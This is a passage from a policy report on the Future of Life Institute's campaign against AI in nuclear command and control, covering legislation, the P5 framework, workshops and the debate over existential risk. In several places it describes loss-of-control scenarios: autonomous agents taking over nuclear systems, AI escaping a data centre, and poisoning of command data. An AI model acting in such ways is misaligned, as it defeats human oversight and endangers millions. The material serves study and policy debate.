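They answered that it would guard against "any future change in policy". A president can replace a nuclear posture review without asking Congress, whereas repealing a law takes a vote. Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons show how flexible a policy can be. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review that Directive 3000.09 normally requires for urgent military need. Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 NDAA by requiring that it be told within 30 days of a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues also quote a January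 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly on AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The memo was not about nuclear launches, but it shows that Pentagon leaders' attitudes can change while a policy remains in force.

The sponsors have the stronger argument on the launch decision itself. The law would do little harm if nobody wants to automate a launch, and it would matter if somebody later did. It would matter most during development, when officials and contractors decide what to build. No court could enforce it in the last minutes of a crisis. A funding ban would influence development more effectively than a statement of policy, particularly if it covered building a system as well as using one.

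The Senate's ban would make permanent only the part of the 2022 policy that is under the least pressure. Commanders want more AI in the earlier steps, and a future government could drop the policy's rule on those steps without violating the ban. Passing the ban might also make members of Congress feel that they had dealt with the subject. FLI's request for human control at each step would avoid these problems, but it is much harder to write into law because Congress would first have to define human control over a warning or a recommendation.

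### The framework for the five powers

A US law would not bind Russia or China, so FLI has also supported the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of meetings between experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council and are known as the P5. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, ran the initiative from January 2022 to December 2024. It began with catastrophic risks in general and gradually focused on AI in NC3. The meetings led to FLI and the Strategic Foresight Group's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, published in February 2025.

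The framework accepts AI as a decision-support tool and proposes ways to make it safer. One measure is to air-gap the launch command from both the decision-support and early-warning systems, so that a false alarm could not start a launch unless a person acted on it. This goes further than the separation from CJADC2 that FLI asked for in 2024, since it would also cut the launch command off from the nuclear forces' own warning software. A person could still act on a bad recommendation from the decision-support system.

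To address that weakness, the framework also calls for a second source of input for comparison wherever a state uses probabilistic AI to detect threats. If two detectors each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same night only about once in a million nights. Most of that benefit disappears when the same conditions trigger both. In 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a false alarm from the Soviet satellites that Petrov was monitoring, and a second program using the same satellite data might well have made the same mistake. The framework partly allows for this by suggesting research into backup algorithms trained on different data. A different kind of sensor, which US practice already calls for, is probably a better check.

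The five states would also promise not to use AI to attack each other's nuclear command systems, including by poisoning their data. Other proposals include a shared glossary, a crisis channel for reporting AI malfunctions, and a new intergovernmental agency.

FLI and the Strategic Foresight Group acknowledge that this would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is invisible and highly secret, so they call full transparency perhaps "utopian" and leave it for the distant future. The National Security Commission argued, in a passage FLI had quoted in its primer, that even a promise nobody can verify may help, because a state that believes its rivals are not building risky command systems has less reason to build one itself. The promise helps only if rivals believe it, and a public law that is difficult to repeal would be more credible to them than a speech, which is a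 further point in favour of a US ban.

### What the governments have said together

The framework's main political request is that the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declare that humans will keep responsibility for nuclear decisions, including the decision-support and communication systems behind them. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group think this is achievable because the five have already made similar statements alone or in small groups. The five also have a model in their leaders' joint statement of January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

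Joint statements on AI since then have been patchier. In September 2024, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, about 60 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, endorsed human control where AI is used in nuclear command. China and Russia did not. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision, which was less than the United States had asked for in February 2023, when it urged all states to follow much the same rule as its own 2022 policy.

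In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Their opposition is a poor sign for a joint declaration, especially one covering decision support, although a government can believe in human control and still oppose a resolution because of its wording or the forum.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. As Bessent described it, the agreement covers far more decisions than the one between Biden and Xi but sets a weaker requirement, because an officer who only pressed the button would count as "involved".

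## How FLI links nuclear risk to existential risk from AI, and how experts respond

FLI presents the use of AI in nuclear command as one case of a wider danger, that people will lose control of AI. Most accounts of losing control involve either a rogue AI with its own aims or a person who deliberately misuses the technology. In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Aguirre, Tegmark and Javorsky add a "third way", in which people willingly hand functional control to AI "under the illusion that they still have it". The officer who presses the button because the screen reads 97 per cent has lost control in this third way.

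### From nuclear command to all of AI

Tegmark moved quickly from the film to human extinction in his 2023 interview with TIME. Asked whether guardrails on military AI would be enough, he replied that the US government opposed a treaty that would force adversaries to adopt them, and that guardrails would not address hacking or uncertainty over what is true. His biggest concern about AI was that "humanity gets driven extinct in the coming decades" by the superhuman systems that companies are racing to build. He wanted a government agency to approve potentially dangerous AI products before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

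Chaudhry and Klein proposed a similar remedy that November without basing their argument on the risk of extinction. They argued that nuclear policy alone cannot deal with AI-driven disinformation and cyberattacks, because private companies also build powerful AI for civilians. They therefore asked the United States to audit and license advanced civilian systems. Evaluators would check whether a system could spread misinformation that worsens a crisis or help someone attack military command networks.

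Aguirre's preface to the 2025 framework, which FLI published with the Strategic Foresight Group, begins with the broader question of which decisions people must keep under meaningful control as AI improves. He puts nuclear weapons first. In his view, most leaders and experts already agree about the launch button, and the "thorny questions" concern AI's part in gathering information and preparing the decision.

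Later in 2025, FLI began calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. FLI lists more than 134,000 signatures on the statement calling for the ban.

Together, these texts argue that rivalry and time pressure lead people to depend on AI even where a mistake could kill millions, and that people don't notice how much control they have given up because they keep formal authority. They also argue that rules for nuclear forces can't contain the danger, because much of the technology comes from civilian companies, and that governments should therefore regulate advanced AI in general and forbid the most powerful kind for now.

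FLI has also rehearsed a scenario closer to rogue AI. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, it and the magazine *Foreign Policy* ran an exercise for participants from the UN, NATO, the US Congress, industry and elsewhere. According to FLI, the exercise simulated how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could cause a catastrophic loss of human control after armed forces and others deployed them. *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, an FLI newsletter from spring 2026, announced a synthesis report, but neither it nor FLI's other newsletter on the exercise describes what the participants did or how the exercise ended. An exercise that assumes a loss of control could show how officials respond to one, but it can't show how likely one is.

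### Does the film support the wider fear?

AI could contribute to human extinction by making nuclear war more likely or by escaping human control. The film is about nuclear war. The disaster it depicts requires a wrong or misleading assessment, too little time and people who defer to the software, but not an AI that has its own aims or is very capable. The false alarm that Petrov faced came from far simpler technology.

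Specialists in loss of control often use the term differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines it as models departing from their authorised constraints until an operator can no longer prevent the outcome. In the earlier example of the two warships, the software did what its owners authorised, so better methods for making AI obey instructions would not have helped. Conversely, keeping AI out of nuclear command would do little about a system that escaped from a company's data centre.

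Human behaviour carries over from one danger to the other. If officers can't keep using their own judgement in the one field where everybody accepts the stakes, it is hard to be confident that companies and ministries will do so with more capable systems. But nuclear command is not typical. An officer assessing a warning may have four minutes, while a ministry choosing software usually has months. Nuclear forces also have a cautious culture. At the Federation of American Scientists' February 2025 workshop, participants with government experience said that people in NC3 were unwilling to take risks.

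Some participants did worry about autonomous agents taking over the nuclear system, and proposed air gaps to stop them spreading. Someone also suggested that an agent might take over and prevent a launch. The workshop summary describes how people adapt to AI as a less conspicuous problem than AI agents, and warns that officers who rely on software may lose the skills they need when it fails. This warning is much closer to FLI's third way than to its fear of superintelligence.

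### How bad would the war be?

On its web page for the film, FLI warns that nuclear winter "could kill 2 in 3 people on Earth". The figure appears to come from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, which FLI recommends on the same page. They modelled six wars that would put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and estimated how much the cold and dark would reduce crops, fishing and livestock. In the largest war, between the United States and Russia, more than 5 billion people could die, most of them from hunger and many in countries that no bomb had hit. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion.

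FLI's figure describes the study's worst case, which involves about 4,400 warheads and assumes that international food trade stops. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the two countries to deploy fewer warheads than that, 3,100 between them, though both hold others in reserve.

Scientists disagree mainly about how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate for long. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot would stay too low. Robock and others objected that Reisner's team had modelled fires in a thinly built suburb, which has far less to burn than a dense city. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the amount of fuel on the ground makes a large difference, which partly supports both sides. These studies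 concern a much smaller war than the one behind FLI's figure, so they don't settle whether that figure is right. FLI has also taken a side in the dispute, since Robock shared the award it gave to nuclear winter researchers in 2022.

Even the worst case would leave more than 2 billion survivors, so humanity would not go extinct. It could still be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered, but a crop model can't be used to predict whether it would. FLI's case about nuclear command and control hardly depends on this, because the explosions alone kill about 360 million people in the US–Russian scenario.

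### What a launch ban would leave alone

Even if every nuclear-armed state banned AI from the launch decision and obeyed the ban, an attacker could still use AI to find unknown flaws in a command network. Chaudhry and Klein warn that an attacker could also use it to trick or blackmail people in important positions there. Fake videos would remain a danger too. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group add that a conventional war can turn nuclear however little AI there is in NC3.

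AI could also make it easier to find an enemy's missiles. A state that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early. The framework's co-authors think this problem mainly concerns China, which relies on mobile land-based launchers, because the other four recognised nuclear powers depend more on submarines. But submarines may not stay hidden. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a future in which AI produces a century of progress in military science every decade. Before the last planned US Columbia-class submarine was first deployed, that science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the submarine's working life. OpenAI presents this as a problem to prepare for and does not predict when it might happen.

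Licensing could make it harder to use an American model to write the blackmail message or find the flaw in the network. It would have less effect on models that other countries build or that people have already downloaded, and civilian licensing wouldn't stop a military from tracking missiles with its own software. The nuclear case gives moderate support to FLI's call for licensing and much less to its call for a ban on superintelligence. The submarine problem is the best nuclear argument for limiting AI's capabilities, since the danger would grow as AI got better at science, even if no state put AI into NC3, but FLI's nuclear papers focus more on error, speed and deference.

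### The meetings FLI paid for

The February 2025 workshop opened an 18-month project that FLI funded and helped to organise. Aguirre wrote a background paper, and the Federation of American Scientists thanks him and Chaudhry for their partnership. The Federation states that its reports don't necessarily reflect the funder's views, and some of the findings are awkward for FLI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a second nuclear meeting, which more than 60 people attended in February 2026. They divided the possible uses of AI into eight groups and found that the risk ranged from fairly low in research to extreme in some kinds of decision support. They considered the labels "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" unhelpful, since AI is already in parts of the nuclear enterprise, and thought the debate would be better if it specified the system,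 its function and the human's role.

They were closer to FLI on speed. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis by leaving room for diplomacy. The Federation also proposed "firebreaks", which would require new tests and approval before a tool bought for a supporting task could be used in decision-making. This seems one of the more practical answers to the third way, because an institution can give up control through a series of small purchases that nobody sees as important.

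The participants found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons informative but incomplete. Both attract enormous investment and raise fears of an arms race. But governments built the bomb and kept control of it, whereas private companies lead AI development. The effects of a nuclear explosion are also much better understood than the risks of AI. Participants doubted that anyone could simply copy the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI.

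Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained part of the difficulty in a paper for that meeting. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has set the amount of each that it considers significant (8 kilograms for plutonium). No comparable amount of computing power marks an AI system as dangerous, because data, training methods and design matter too. Panda also doubts that an AI breakthrough would be as obvious as Hiroshima was. Even with nuclear weapons, President Truman apparently still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb well after its first test in 1949. Both points would make FLI's ban on superintelligence harder to verify.

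Panda's other lessons support FLI's case. He attributes the Cuban Missile Crisis and similar scares largely to misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations, so an AI that did what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent such crises. He suggests expanding the US programme that vets nuclear personnel for reliability, because there are public reports of people's behaviour changing after they interact with AI.

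Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and a former Pentagon official, was less worried in a second paper. He thinks AI would only modestly increase the risk of a false alarm. He also ranks planning among the safer uses, although the 2025 participants had placed it among the riskier ones. Long would strictly limit some uses, including letting AI redirect missiles during an attack.

Long's account of presidential advice comes close to the third way. The President now has a paper binder, the "Black Book", for nuclear decisions. Long imagines moving its pages to a tablet, then adding links to databases, then adding software that predicts what the President wants to know, and finally adding software that recommends a course of action. Each change could be reasonable, but each probably adds risk. No step obviously hands the President's decision to AI, so a law that bans AI from making it might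 never apply.

Long also answers the claim that autocrats would never delegate a launch. A ruler who trusts no successor might want an AI copy of his own judgement to retaliate after his death, though Long doesn't know whether such a copy is possible.

The closing report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), drew on workshops with more than 300 people. It sorts opinion on AI into three views: a "mirage" that will disappoint, a "normal technology" that institutions can manage, and an "autonomous power" that might escape control. The film fits the "normal technology" view, whose risks include automation bias, and Tegmark's fear of extinction fits the "autonomous power" view. The Federation looks for policies that would work under either of these two views, without choosing between them. Its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) notes that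 people who expect superintelligence may want revolutionary regulation, while others expect defences to spread over the next couple of decades. A government could therefore accept everything FLI recommends for NC3 and still reject its proposed ban on superintelligence.

At the launch, Aguirre called AI a "force multiplier" across nuclear, biological, cyber and military systems (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The closing report's formula for risk, threat times vulnerability times consequence, illustrates the idea. If AI raised each factor by 20 per cent, risk would rise by 73 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73), though nobody can measure the three factors well enough to say whether AI has this effect.

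### Support and criticism from elsewhere

Organizations other than FLI also fund work on AI and nuclear war. The AI Frontiers commentator lists the Pentagon, the US Department of Energy, Anthropic and several large foundations among them. The Australian government funded a project, led by Toni Erskine at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. It overlaps with FLI's concern about the advice that comes before an order.

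Others support regulation without predicting a rogue AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* dismisses the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity as a "fantasy" and argues for state intervention because of what AI may do to human judgement in war. This position is close to the third way. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) also calls for international rules for military AI, and describes current efforts as too slow and fragmented.

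The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, criticizes the existential framing, arguing that catastrophic risks with serious consequences for national security are overlooked amid two more prominent debates, one about bias and discrimination and the other about human extinction (CNAS, 2024). FLI's policy papers on NC3 address these overlooked risks. Tegmark's interview is more open to the criticism because it begins with a specific military problem but soon turns to superhuman AI.

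The AI Frontiers commentator goes further, arguing that the whole field is focused on the wrong problem. Instead of taking "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, the commentator says, governments should limit hypersonic missiles, invest in defence and teach leaders what AI can and cannot do. The commentary offers no evidence that the money or attention would otherwise have gone to those causes. By contrast, Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes the risks of AI-enabled warfare as under-studied and under-funded. The charge of distraction also applies only partly to FLI, because Chaudhry and Klein's 2023 paper recommends better hotlines between rival leaders, which would also be useful in crises that don't involve AI.

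The same commentator gives a reason to consider nuclear risk and AI risk together. Leaders may fear that a rival who pulls ahead in AI will stay ahead permanently, which makes this arms race more frightening than earlier ones. That fear could unsettle nuclear-armed states long before anyone builds a superintelligence. FLI wants to stop the race, but its warnings that superhuman AI may be close could also give governments another reason to speed up AI development.
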